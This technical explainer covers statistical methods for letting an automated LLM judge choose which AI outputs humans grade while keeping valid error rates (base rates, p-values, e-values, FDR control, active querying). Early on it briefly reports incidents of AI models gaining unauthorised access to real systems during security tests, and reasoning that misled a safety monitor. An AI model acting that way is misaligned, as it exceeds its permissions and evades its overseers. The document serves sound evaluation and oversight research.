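# Using a cheap automated judge to decide which AI outputs humans grade, with valid error rates

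## Human grades, automated judges and the error rates at stake

People grade AI outputs when no mechanical check can settle whether an output was acceptable. A grader reads the output against a written rubric and records a verdict, such as that a model gave dangerous instructions, or that an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) exceeded its permissions. This is slow and expensive. An automated judge, usually another language model with the rubric in its prompt, can score every output cheaply. The judge in *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay inside the limits of a security assignment, cost about 23 US cents per run. But a judge makes errors, and nobody knows how many until people have graded some of the same outputs. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have therefore developed ways to use the judge's scores to choose which outputs people grade,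 while still making final claims about the model with a stated error rate.

There can be far too many outputs for people to read. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for further cases, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (just under 2%) that the scan flagged. An earlier, much smaller search had missed the fourth incident because the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts overlooked the set that contained it. The cases a judge misses can be serious ones. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, it found that they would have missed the incident that concerned it most, because the reasoning in that transcript misled the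 monitor into treating the environment as a simulation.

Some developers already use cheap automated scores to help choose what humans review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations and gives it a priority score for human review. On one model, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't show how often human graders would have agreed. A false-positive rate of 1% is also harder to interpret than it looks, as a small worked example shows.

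### Two shortcuts that fail

Suppose a model has produced 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are bad. The evaluator does not know how many are bad. The judge flags 90% of the bad outputs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, so its specificity is 95%.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The obvious shortcut is to take the judge's verdicts as final. Of its 67 flags, 49 are false, or 73%. The judge is good at its job by the usual measures, and most of its accusations are still wrong, because good outputs outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1 and a small error rate on a large group produces many errors. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula for precision, the share of flags that are correct:

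$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of bad cases, and 1 − specificity is the rate of false flags among good cases. The same judge would have a precision of 82% at $p$ = 20% and below 2% at $p$ = 0.1%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this problem with the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when judging evidence for it.

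*ScopeBench* shows the effect with one real judge and two sets of runs. Five annotators graded an earlier set of 100 runs and, by majority vote, found violations in 74. The judge wrongly flagged 9 of the other 26, yet 89% of its flags were correct. In the main test, the judge wrongly flagged only about a tenth of the runs without violations. But 72% of its flags were correct, a lower share than before, because violations made up only about a fifth of the runs it reviewed.

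Overall agreement with human graders does not reveal the problem either. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a language-model judge of hateful text matched the human label in 86.4% of cases on one dataset and 87.6% on another. In the example above, the judge agrees with the human grade on 949 of 1,000 outputs. A program that never flagged anything would agree on 980 but find no failures.

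An evaluator might drop the individual flags and only report how many there are. This fails too: 67 flags in 1,000 suggest a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the size and direction of this bias. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the expected share of flags is

$$(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,\theta + (1 - \text{specificity}),$$

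which here comes to $0.85\,\theta + 0.05$. The flags overstate the failure rate whenever it is below one third and understate it above that, so a model that fails rarely will look worse than it is. A large sample does not help. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, on tests of 1,000 answers. The ordinary 95% confidence interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error happened to cancel.

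Comparing two models by the judge's raw scores is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a correction that suits the judge's errors on one model may not suit its errors on the other, and that any such correction needs human-labelled data. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines nonetheless treat the judge's outputs as correct, or adjust them with rules of thumb such as varying the prompt.

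A more careful evaluator might send the 67 flagged outputs to human graders and ignore the rest. Grading removes the false flags and leaves a list of 18 genuine failures, which may be all that someone repairing the model needs. But it gives a misleading estimate of the overall failure rate. The graders found 18 bad outputs among 67, a rate of 27%, but the true rate is 2%. The judge picked those outputs because they looked bad, so their failure rate is a poor guide to the rate among the other 933.

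Dividing by all 1,000 outputs gives 1.8%. This is a lower bound on the error rate, and it is close to the true rate only because this judge misses few bad outputs. If the judge had caught only 9 of the 20 bad outputs, the same calculation would have given 0.9%. The evaluator could not have detected the problem from the graders' results, because no human would have read the outputs the judge missed.

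The remedy is to have people also read some unflagged cases and to record each case's chance of being selected. For *ScopeBench*, an expert read 100 runs in which the mechanical check had found no violation, 50 flagged by the judge and 50 not, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert found 36 violations, all among the flagged runs. But 36% overstates the violation rate, because half the sample was flagged, while the judge had flagged only 331 of all 1,213 runs of this kind. Weighting the flagged and unflagged results by their shares of the 1,213 runs gives an estimate of about 20%.

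Finding no violations in the 50 unflagged runs of that sample is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the violation rate among unflagged runs could still be nearly 6%, or about 50 missed violations in the 882 runs that the judge did not flag. Smaller checks support weaker conclusions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of agents that do more than the user asked, a person checked ten runs for each of three judges: four that the judge had flagged, three that it had cleared and three borderline ones. The study presents this check as a way to detect a badly miscalibrated judge, not as a tight bound on the judge's error rate, which seems right for samples of ten.

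### Evidence about one scenario

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single bad output can be due to chance. Evaluators therefore often sample several outputs in the same situation, or scenario, and estimate how often the model fails there. For example, an evaluator might have 20 outputs from each of K = 1,000 scenarios, or 20,000 outputs in all. The evaluator considers a failure rate of up to 5% tolerable in any one scenario and wants to know which scenarios exceed it.

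For each scenario, the evaluator tests the null hypothesis that the model's failure rate is at most 5%. Rejecting this hypothesis means claiming that the model fails more often than that. The evaluator wants to limit how often they reject the hypothesis when it is true, which is called a type-I error.

The traditional measure of evidence is the p-value, a number $P$ between 0 and 1 calculated from the data. It is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

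$$\Pr(P \le s) \le s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } [0,1].$$

Small values are therefore rare under the null hypothesis and count as evidence against it. An evaluator who rejects it whenever $P \le 0.05$ will wrongly accuse the model in at most 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis holds. The 5% limit applies only to those cases, so it does not mean that 95% of the accusations are right. Reading it that way repeats the base-rate fallacy, with p-values in place of flags.

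An e-value $E$ measures evidence on a different scale. It is a number that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true:

$$E \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[E] \le 1.$$

Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain the definition as a bet. A sceptic pays one dollar for a contract that returns $E$ dollars once the data are in. If the null hypothesis is true, the contract returns at most one dollar on average. A return of 30 dollars is therefore either luck or a sign that the null hypothesis is false.

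An e-value $E$ can be converted to a p-value. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2024) uses a one-line argument to bound how often large e-values occur under the null hypothesis. Whenever $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, the product $\alpha E$ is at least 1, so under the null the probability of this is at most the expected value of $\alpha E$, which is at most $\alpha$. For example, an e-value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. The same bound makes $1/E$ (capped at 1) a valid p-value.

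The reciprocal of a p-value $P$, however, is not generally an e-value. Under a true null hypothesis, $P$ is often spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which case $1/P$ has an infinite expected value, while an e-value's can be at most 1. A valid conversion therefore has to produce smaller values overall. For example, *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives $P^{-1/2} - 1$, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9, compared with a reciprocal of 100.

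Both p-values and e-values are worth keeping, because p-values often give the stronger test when their assumptions hold, while e-values need weaker assumptions. The definition of an e-value restricts only an average, and averages are easy to combine. The mean of several e-values for the same null hypothesis is also an e-value, however the individual ones depend on each other. This matters when a judge helps choose the data, because its errors may be related to the human grades in unknown ways.

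A test that never rejects anything satisfies every definition above, so an evaluator also needs power, the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. Here, that is the chance of finding a real failure. Whether a test is valid, meaning that it keeps the promised error rate, depends on proof and assumptions. Its power also depends on how bad the failures are, how many outputs people grade and how useful the automated judge is.

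### From one scenario to a thousand

A threshold that suits one scenario produces many false claims across a thousand. Suppose the model exceeds the tolerated rate in 20 of 1,000 scenarios and the evaluator rejects wherever $P \le 0.05$. The other 980 can yield up to 49 false claims on average, as many as the judge's false flags in the earlier example. Human grading does not remove this problem, which comes from the large number of scenarios where the model is within the tolerated rate.

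Benjamini and Hochberg proposed in 1995 that researchers control the share of false claims instead. Suppose a procedure returns a list of discoveries, the scenarios in which it claims a failure. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the fraction of that list for which the null hypothesis is in fact true, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value:

$$\text{FDP} = \frac{\text{number of false discoveries}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of discoveries})}, \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}[\text{FDP}].$$

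The maximum in the denominator only prevents division by zero, so an empty list counts as having no errors. A procedure controls the FDR at level $\alpha$ if the FDR never exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, at most a tenth of the list is false on average over repetitions of the whole exercise, though any particular list may contain a larger share of errors.

The standard way to obtain such a list from p-values is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, or BH:

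1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with the limit $\alpha i / K$.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its limit, and call it k.
4. Claim the k scenarios with the smallest p-values as discoveries, or none if no p-value meets its limit.

Wang and Ramdas introduced the counterpart for e-values, called e-BH:

1. Sort the K e-values from largest to smallest.
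2. Compare the i-th largest with the threshold $K / (\alpha i)$.
3. Find the largest i whose e-value is at or above its threshold, and call it k.
4. Claim the k scenarios with the largest e-values, or none if no e-value meets its threshold.

This example applies both to five scenarios, with $\alpha$ = 0.1 and K = 5. The p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6, and the e-values are 60, 30, 18, 2 and 0.5. They compare with their limits as follows.

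| Rank i | p-value | BH limit (at most) | e-value | e-BH threshold (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 18 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 10 |

Rank 3 is the last to pass in both columns, so each procedure makes three discoveries. The earlier ranks don't all have to pass. If the smallest p-value had been 0.025, it would have missed its own limit of 0.02, but BH would still have counted it as a discovery, because the p-value of 0.05 at rank 3 passes and BH also counts every smaller p-value.

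The limits relax as the list grows, so strong evidence in one scenario helps the others qualify. They tighten as the total number of scenarios, K, increases. With K = 1,000 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, a lone discovery requires a p-value of at most 0.0001 or an e-value of at least 10,000. When 50 scenarios qualify together, each needs a p-value of at most 0.005 or an e-value of at least 200. The guarantee for BH depends on how the p-values are related across scenarios, whereas e-BH controls the FDR however the e-values are related.

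### Which question is the evaluator asking?

BH requires a valid p-value for every scenario, and e-BH requires a valid e-value. In the running example, that would mean collecting 20,000 human grades, which the evaluator hoped to avoid. Researchers have found three ways to use fewer grades, and each addresses a different question.

- **Which cases are failures?** Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values*, assume nothing about the judge, use its scores to set the known probability with which each scenario goes to human graders, and return a list of failures with a controlled FDR.
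- **Which verdicts can be trusted?** An evaluator can compare the judge with people on a sample of cases and then accept its verdicts only where it is confident enough, so as to limit the selective error rate, the share of errors among the verdicts it accepts.
- **How common are failures?** Methods such as that of Lee and colleagues combine the judge's scores with a human-graded sample to estimate one overall failure rate, with a margin of error, and do not try to identify the individual failures.

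Answering one of these questions is a poor substitute for answering another. An engineer cannot tell from a failure rate of 2% which outputs to examine. If a regulator has a list of 15 failures, nearly all of them real, the model may still have 20 failures or 200, because the length of the list depends on the power of the test. The verdicts that can be trusted also may not be the ones an evaluator needs. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the judge cleared 933 and was wrong about only 2 of them, an error rate of 0.2%, but 73% of its flags were false. An evaluator can rely on that judge to release good outputs without further reading, but not to establish that particular outputs are failures.

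## How human grades become p-values and e-values

If a grader finds that an output contains dangerous instructions, and the evaluator accepts the verdict as final, that output is a failure and no test is needed. An evaluator needs a test only for claims that go beyond the graded outputs. For a single ungraded output, statisticians use conformal p-values, which compare its judge score with the scores of outputs that people have graded. The claim that a model fails too often in a scenario also needs a test, even after 20 grades, because the model could produce different outputs next time.

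Small samples can easily hide such failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports repeated runs of a small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, on fixed prompts. About 5.5% of outputs failed even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Estimates of the failure rate were near zero with a few samples and stabilised only after a moderate number of repetitions.

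The usual approach is to treat each output as the toss of a biased coin. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does so for a fixed model, prompt and temperature. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives every input its own probability of success and, in its simulations, compares each probability with a 95% threshold. This is equivalent to tolerating a 5% failure rate, although the method starts from prior beliefs about the probabilities and does not use p-values or e-values.

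### The binomial p-value

Suppose graders read all 20 outputs from one of the 1,000 scenarios and find $x$ failures. The null hypothesis is that the scenario's failure rate, $\theta$, is at most 5%, and the p-value is the probability of finding at least $x$ failures if the rate is exactly 5%:

$$P = \sum_{k=x}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{20-k}.$$

One failure gives $P$ = 0.64, so it is no evidence against the model. Four failures give $P$ = 0.016.

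The formula uses a rate of exactly 5%, but the null hypothesis also includes every lower rate. This is safe because a lower failure rate makes $x$ or more failures less likely, so the formula can only overstate $P$. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), a study of when a reasoning model can safely stop thinking early, uses the same argument in reverse for a test in which few errors are the evidence.

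Because failures come in whole numbers, the test's false-positive rate is below the nominal 5%. An evaluator who rejects the null hypothesis when $P \le 0.05$ needs at least four failures, and a scenario whose true failure rate is at the 5% limit produces four or more only 1.6% of the time.

### The likelihood-ratio e-value

To obtain an e-value, the evaluator names a specific alternative, such as a failure rate of 50%, and compares how well the two rates predict each grade. A failure has probability 0.5 under the alternative and 0.05 at the limit of the null hypothesis, so it multiplies the e-value by 10. A pass multiplies it by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.526. After 20 grades,

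$$E = 10^{x} \left(\frac{0.5}{0.95}\right)^{20-x}.$$

For $E$ to be an e-value, its expected value must be at most 1 for every failure rate up to 5%. If the true rate is $\theta$, the expected multiplier for one output is

$$10\,\theta + 0.526\,(1-\theta) = 0.526 + 9.474\,\theta.$$

At $\theta$ = 0.05 this expected value is exactly 1 (before rounding), and at any lower rate it is less than 1. The outputs are independent, so the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, and it is also at most 1. For example, at a failure rate of 2%, the expected value of $E$ after 20 outputs is about 0.001. Ramdas and Wang prove the same result for a wide class of one-sided tests.

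The table compares the p-value with this e-value and with a second e-value that uses an alternative of 20%. Each failure multiplies the second e-value by 4, and each pass multiplies it by 0.842.

| Failures in 20 | p-value | e-value against 50% | e-value against 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.02 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.35 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.0026 | 6.6 | 78 |
| 6 | 0.00033 | 125 | 370 |
| 7 | 0.000034 | 2,400 | 1,750 |
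| 8 | 0.0000029 | 45,000 | 8,300 |

Seven failures bring the p-value below 0.0001, the limit for a lone discovery among the 1,000 scenarios, but the e-value against 50% takes eight to reach its threshold of 10,000. The extra failure hardly matters if the model's true failure rate is 50%, because the probability of at least seven failures is then 94% and of at least eight is 87%. At a true failure rate of 30%, these probabilities fall to 39% and 23%.

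The e-value is valid even if the alternative is wrong, but a poor choice of alternative reduces power. With an alternative of 50%, the e-value tends to grow only if the true failure rate is above about 22%. If a scenario's true rate is 10%, the null hypothesis is false, yet further grading will usually shrink this e-value. An alternative of 20% lowers the threshold for growth to about 11%, but gives weaker evidence when failures are very common.

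The evaluator can also hedge by averaging several e-values. The two in the table average about 42 for five failures and 247 for six. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) similarly averages five bets of different sizes when ranking models on a leaderboard. The evaluator must choose the alternative before seeing the grades or the judge's scores on the same outputs, because those scores may predict the grades.

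### Stopping early or adding grades

Grading all 20 outputs can be wasteful. Suppose the first six grades in a scenario are fail, fail, pass, fail, fail, fail. The e-value against 50% is already about 53,000, and graders could skip the other 14 outputs. In another scenario, seven failures in 20 give an e-value of 2,400. The evaluator might want to sample a twenty-first output in the hope of reaching 10,000, since one more failure would raise the e-value to about 24,000.

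Both decisions are legitimate, because the e-value updated after each grade is an e-process: a sequence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis whenever the evaluator stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the grades seen so far. Ville's inequality then bounds the chance that the sequence ever becomes large. If $E_n$ is the e-value after $n$ grades and the null hypothesis is true,

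$$\Pr\left(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

The betting analogy explains why. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets all their money on each new grade, at odds that are fair or worse if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, no rule for when to stop gives an expected profit. A sceptic who plans to stop at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, since a higher chance would make their expected final balance more than one dollar.

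The binomial p-value has no such protection. Suppose a scenario's failure rate is exactly 5%, and the evaluator recalculates $P$ after each of the 20 grades, stopping as soon as it is 0.05 or less. The evaluator will falsely reject the null hypothesis 10.4% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a single calculation after all 20 grades. Almost half of that 10.4% comes from the first output, since a failure there gives $P$ = 0.05. An evaluator who instead stops when the e-value against 50% reaches 20 will falsely reject it in about 2% of such scenarios. With no limit on the number of grades, repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value will typically lead to a rejection eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

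Repeatedly checking results is a practical problem for AI evaluation. Khosravi and Huo simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as results arrived. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has a stopping rule with no maximum number of test items, and its documentation notes that checking the results repeatedly as items are added would inflate the error rate.

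A p-value can even depend on a plan that nobody wrote down. Ramdas and Wang give the example of eight coin tosses that all land heads except the third. If the experimenter planned to toss the coin eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. The e-value for testing a fair coin against one that lands heads 80% of the time is 10.7 under both plans.

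### What the stopping rule may use

Graders can stop whenever they like, but they can't freely choose which outputs to read. Suppose a perfect judge sorts the 20 outputs so that graders see the failures first, and the graders stop after two. At a failure rate of 5%, the 20 outputs include at least two failures 26% of the time, and the e-value is then 100. Its expected value would therefore exceed 26, but a valid e-value's expected value is at most 1. Khosravi and Huo avoid this by requiring a random order on a fixed benchmark. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for estimating a model's average score from a partly graded pool, lets the evaluator favour informative outputs but corrects for this by dividing by each output's chance of selection.

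The judge must not influence the decision to stop either. Suppose only two outputs are available and a perfect judge has already scored both. The evaluator stops after the first grade if it is a failure and the judge predicts a pass next, and otherwise reads both. At a failure rate of 5%, this raises the expected e-value from 1 to 1.225. The judge can safely help choose scenarios if graders then read all 20 outputs, or read them in the order the model produced them and decide when to stop from the grades alone.

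Grades from other scenarios raise a similar concern. Xu, Wang and Ramdas, in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, show that researchers can shift sampling towards promising hypotheses and stop at any time while controlling the FDR. Their proof assumes that each e-process stays valid when the decision to stop uses results from all the hypotheses. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, note that an e-process built from one hypothesis's data may not meet this assumption, because results for other hypotheses can reveal information about that hypothesis's future data.

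Such leaks do not arise if the model generates every output independently. They could arise if two scenarios shared some outputs and graders reached those outputs earlier in one scenario than in the other. When the evaluator cannot rule this out, Wang and colleagues describe a repair, which is to take the square root of the largest value the e-process has reached so far and subtract 1. This greatly weakens the evidence, turning an e-value of 10,000 into 99.

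### Converting one kind of evidence into the other

An evaluator who has e-values can use a procedure designed for p-values by treating the reciprocal $1/E$ as a p-value. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that no other general conversion from e-values to p-values does better. The conversion still loses information. For example, six failures give $1/E$ = 0.008, about 24 times the binomial p-value for the same grades. But with the reciprocal, the evaluator can still stop grading early.

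In the other direction there are many valid conversions, called calibrators. A calibrator is a decreasing function $f$ that turns any p-value into an e-value. According to Vovk and Wang, a nonnegative decreasing function qualifies exactly when

$$\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp \le 1.$$

The integral is the expected value of $f(P)$ when $P$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least favourable case under the null hypothesis. A convenient family is

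$$f(p) = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1,$$

whose integral is exactly 1 for every choice of $\kappa$. The reciprocal $1/p$ fails the condition, and Ramdas and Wang compare it to choosing the best bet in hindsight. Someone who names a threshold $r$ in advance may fairly receive $1/r$ dollars if the p-value is at most $r$ and nothing otherwise. Paying $1/p$ would amount to letting them name the threshold after seeing the p-value.

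The evaluator has to fix $\kappa$ in advance for the same reason. Eight failures give a p-value of 0.0000029, which becomes an e-value of about 296 with $\kappa$ = 0.5 and about 9,770 with $\kappa$ = 0.1. The largest e-value possible from this p-value is roughly 10,090, at a $\kappa$ of about 0.08, and it would just pass the threshold for a lone discovery. But the e-value is no longer valid if the evaluator picks $\kappa$ after seeing the p-value. The likelihood ratio gives 45,000 for the same grades, so building an e-value directly is usually better when strong evidence is needed.

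Converting a p-value to an e-value and back weakens the evidence even more. With $\kappa$ = 0.5, the p-value of 0.0000029 becomes an e-value of 296, whose reciprocal is a p-value of 0.0034, more than a thousand times the original. Calibration also doesn't fix a p-value that the evaluator obtained by peeking, because $f(P)$ is an e-value only if $P$ was valid.

### The judge's guess at the evidence

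The evaluator can apply the same formulas to the judge's verdicts without any human grading. If the judge flags $\hat{x}$ of the 20 outputs, replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ gives a proxy e-value $F$ and a proxy p-value $Q$:

$$F = 10^{\hat{x}} \left(\frac{0.5}{0.95}\right)^{20-\hat{x}}, \qquad Q = \sum_{k=\hat{x}}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{20-k}.$$

If the judge gives each output a probability of failure instead of a flag, the evaluator can use the sum of the 20 probabilities as $\hat{x}$ in the formula for $F$, since $\hat{x}$ does not have to be a whole number. Another option is to set $Q = 1/F$ (capped at 1), to match a p-value calculated as $1/E$.

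If the judge agrees with the graders on every output, $F$ equals $E$ and $Q$ equals $P$. Otherwise the proxies can be badly wrong. For example, the judge described earlier flags 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, so in a scenario with a true failure rate of 5%, it flags each output with probability 9.25%. Even if its errors are independent across outputs, the expected value of $F$ is about 870, although the null hypothesis is true. The judge may also make the same mistake throughout a scenario, for example by treating a harmless phrase in the prompt as a sign of danger. If it flags eight outputs and graders would find only one failure, $F$ is 45,000 and $E$ is 0.00005.

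An evaluator who used these proxies directly in BH or e-BH would therefore have no guarantee. Xu and colleagues use them only as guesses at what human grading would show. They require $F$ to be nonnegative and $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, but allow either to depend on the human result in any way. The judge can thus score the same outputs that people may later grade, provided that $E$ or $P$ comes from the human grades and is valid on its own.

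## Assuming nothing about the judge: random querying with known probabilities

Xu and colleagues toss a biased coin for each scenario to decide whether to query it, which means sending it to human graders. The judge's score sets the coin's bias. For every scenario, the evaluator reports an active statistic, which is a p-value or e-value that is valid whether or not humans graded the scenario. It remains valid even if the judge is terrible, because the proof relies only on the human grades and on the coin, whose bias the evaluator knows exactly.

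### The active e-value

The evaluator chooses a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the judge's guess for a scenario is $F$, the probability of a query is

$$h = \left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{F}\right)_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A higher guess makes a query more likely. The active e-value is

$$\tilde{E} = \begin{cases} F & \text{if the scenario is not queried,} \\ (1-\gamma)\,E & \text{if it is queried.} \end{cases}$$

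The table shows three scenarios with $\gamma$ = 0.5. Its last column multiplies $F$ by the chance of no query.

| Judge's guess F | Query probability | Report without a query | Report after a query | Average from unqueried outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | (never happens) | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.5E | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.9975 | 200 | 0.5E | 0.5 |

The last column never exceeds $\gamma$, and most of the proof is in that fact. When $F$ is above $\gamma$, the chance of no query is $\gamma/F$, so unqueried outcomes contribute $F \times \gamma/F = \gamma$ on average. When $F$ is at or below $\gamma$, the evaluator always reports $F$, which is no more than $\gamma$. Queried outcomes contribute at most $(1-\gamma)E$, and under the null hypothesis the expected value of $E$ is at most 1. If $T$ is 1 for a query and 0 otherwise,

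$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{E}] = \mathbb{E}[(1-T)F] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[T E] \le \gamma + (1-\gamma) = 1.$$

Neither half of this bound needs an assumption about the judge. The bound on unqueried outcomes holds separately for each value of $F$, so it doesn't matter how often the judge produces that value or whether it is right. The bound on queried outcomes uses only the fact that $TE$ is never larger than $E$, so it holds even if the judge directs graders to exactly those scenarios where $E$ is large.

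In betting terms, the sceptic splits one dollar between two bets. They spend $\gamma$ dollars on a lottery ticket that pays $F$ dollars with probability $\gamma/F$, which is a fair price for any $F$ above $\gamma$. They bet the rest on the human result, and this second bet pays out only if the ticket loses.

In the example at the end of the last section, the judge misread a harmless phrase and guessed 45,000 when the true e-value was 0.00005. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, the evaluator skips the query and reports 45,000 about once in 90,000 tosses. Otherwise, graders read the scenario and the evaluator reports 0.000025. If the judge made this mistake in all 1,000 scenarios, graders would waste time reading nearly all of them, but the expected number of false reports would be about 0.01.

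Errors in the other direction do more lasting damage. If the judge misses a real failure and gives $F$ = 0.4, nobody reads the scenario, so the evaluator never finds out about the failure. The guarantee still holds because it covers only false reports of failure.

### Why the human result is discounted

Multiplying $E$ by $1-\gamma$, even though people have done all the grading, keeps the expected value of the report from exceeding 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the evaluator instead reported $E$ in full after a query, still with $\gamma$ = 0.5, and that the null hypothesis is true and the judge is rather good. In 99% of repetitions the judge gives $F$ = 2 and graders would find $E$ = 0. In the other 1% the judge gives $F$ = 200 and graders would find $E$ = 100. The expected value of $E$ is 1, but the expected value of the report is about 1.5, because the evaluator sometimes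 reports $F$ = 2 without a query when $E$ is 0, and almost always queries and reports the full 100 when $E$ is 100.

Kuang, Gang and Xia (2025), in *Active Hypothesis Testing under Computational Budgets*, prove that some such division is unavoidable. They allow any query rule $h(F)$, and let the evaluator report any amount $a(F)$ without a query and any multiple $b(F)E$ after one. The report is an e-value for every possible relationship between judge and graders exactly when some number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 satisfies

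$$a(F)\,(1-h(F)) \le \beta \quad \text{and} \quad b(F)\,h(F) \le 1-\beta \quad \text{for every } F.$$

The proof generalises the example above. If the two limits added up to more than 1, a judge could nearly always give the score that yields the most without a query, and give the score that yields the most after a query only on the rare occasions when $E$ is huge.

### The active p-value

The version for p-values starts from the judge's guess $Q$, where small values suggest a failure. The query probability is $1-\gamma Q$, and

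$$\tilde{P} = \begin{cases} Q & \text{if the scenario is not queried,} \\ P/(1-\gamma) & \text{if it is queried.} \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.5, a guess of $Q$ = 0.01 leads to a query with probability 0.995, after which the evaluator reports $2P$.

To prove that $\tilde{P}$ is valid, let the computer toss the coin by drawing a number $U$ evenly between 0 and 1 and querying if $U > \gamma Q$. If there is no query, then $U \le \gamma Q$, so the reported value $Q$ is at least $U/\gamma$. After a query, the reported value is $P/(1-\gamma)$. Either way,

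$$\tilde{P} \ge \min\left(\frac{U}{\gamma},\ \frac{P}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The report can therefore be as small as $s$ only if $U \le \gamma s$ or $P \le (1-\gamma)s$. Under the null hypothesis,

$$\Pr(\tilde{P} \le s) \le \Pr(U \le \gamma s) + \Pr\big(P \le (1-\gamma)s\big) \le \gamma s + (1-\gamma)s = s.$$

The judge's guess $Q$ does not appear in the last line. We can add the two probabilities however $U$ and $P$ are related, so the proof does not assume that the judge and the graders err independently. The parameter $\gamma$ again divides an allowance, here the permitted chance $s$ of a small p-value, with up to $\gamma s$ allotted to the coin and the rest to the human grades.

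Xu and colleagues also give a p-value with no penalty after a query, but it requires a $Q$ that is independent of $P$ and has a known distribution under the null hypothesis.

### How much grading each version requires

For promising scenarios, where $F$ is at least 1, the two versions have the same query probability if the evaluator sets $Q = 1/F$ and $P = 1/E$. The reported p-value is then the reciprocal of the reported e-value.

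The e-value and p-value versions differ for unpromising scenarios, which are usually the majority. An e-value can fall far below 1, so $F$ can reflect how strongly the judge's flags favour the null hypothesis, and the query probability is zero once $F$ is at or below $\gamma$. A p-value cannot exceed 1, and at $Q = 1$ the query probability is still $1-\gamma$, so the p-value version queries every scenario with at least that probability, however harmless the scenario looks.

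The next table shows both versions applied to the running example with $\gamma$ = 0.5. $F$ is the proxy e-value against a failure rate of 50%, and $Q$ is the proxy binomial p-value.

| Outputs flagged, of 20 | F | Query probability, e-value version | Q | Query probability, p-value version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000003 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
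| 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 0.92 | 0.0026 | 0.999 |
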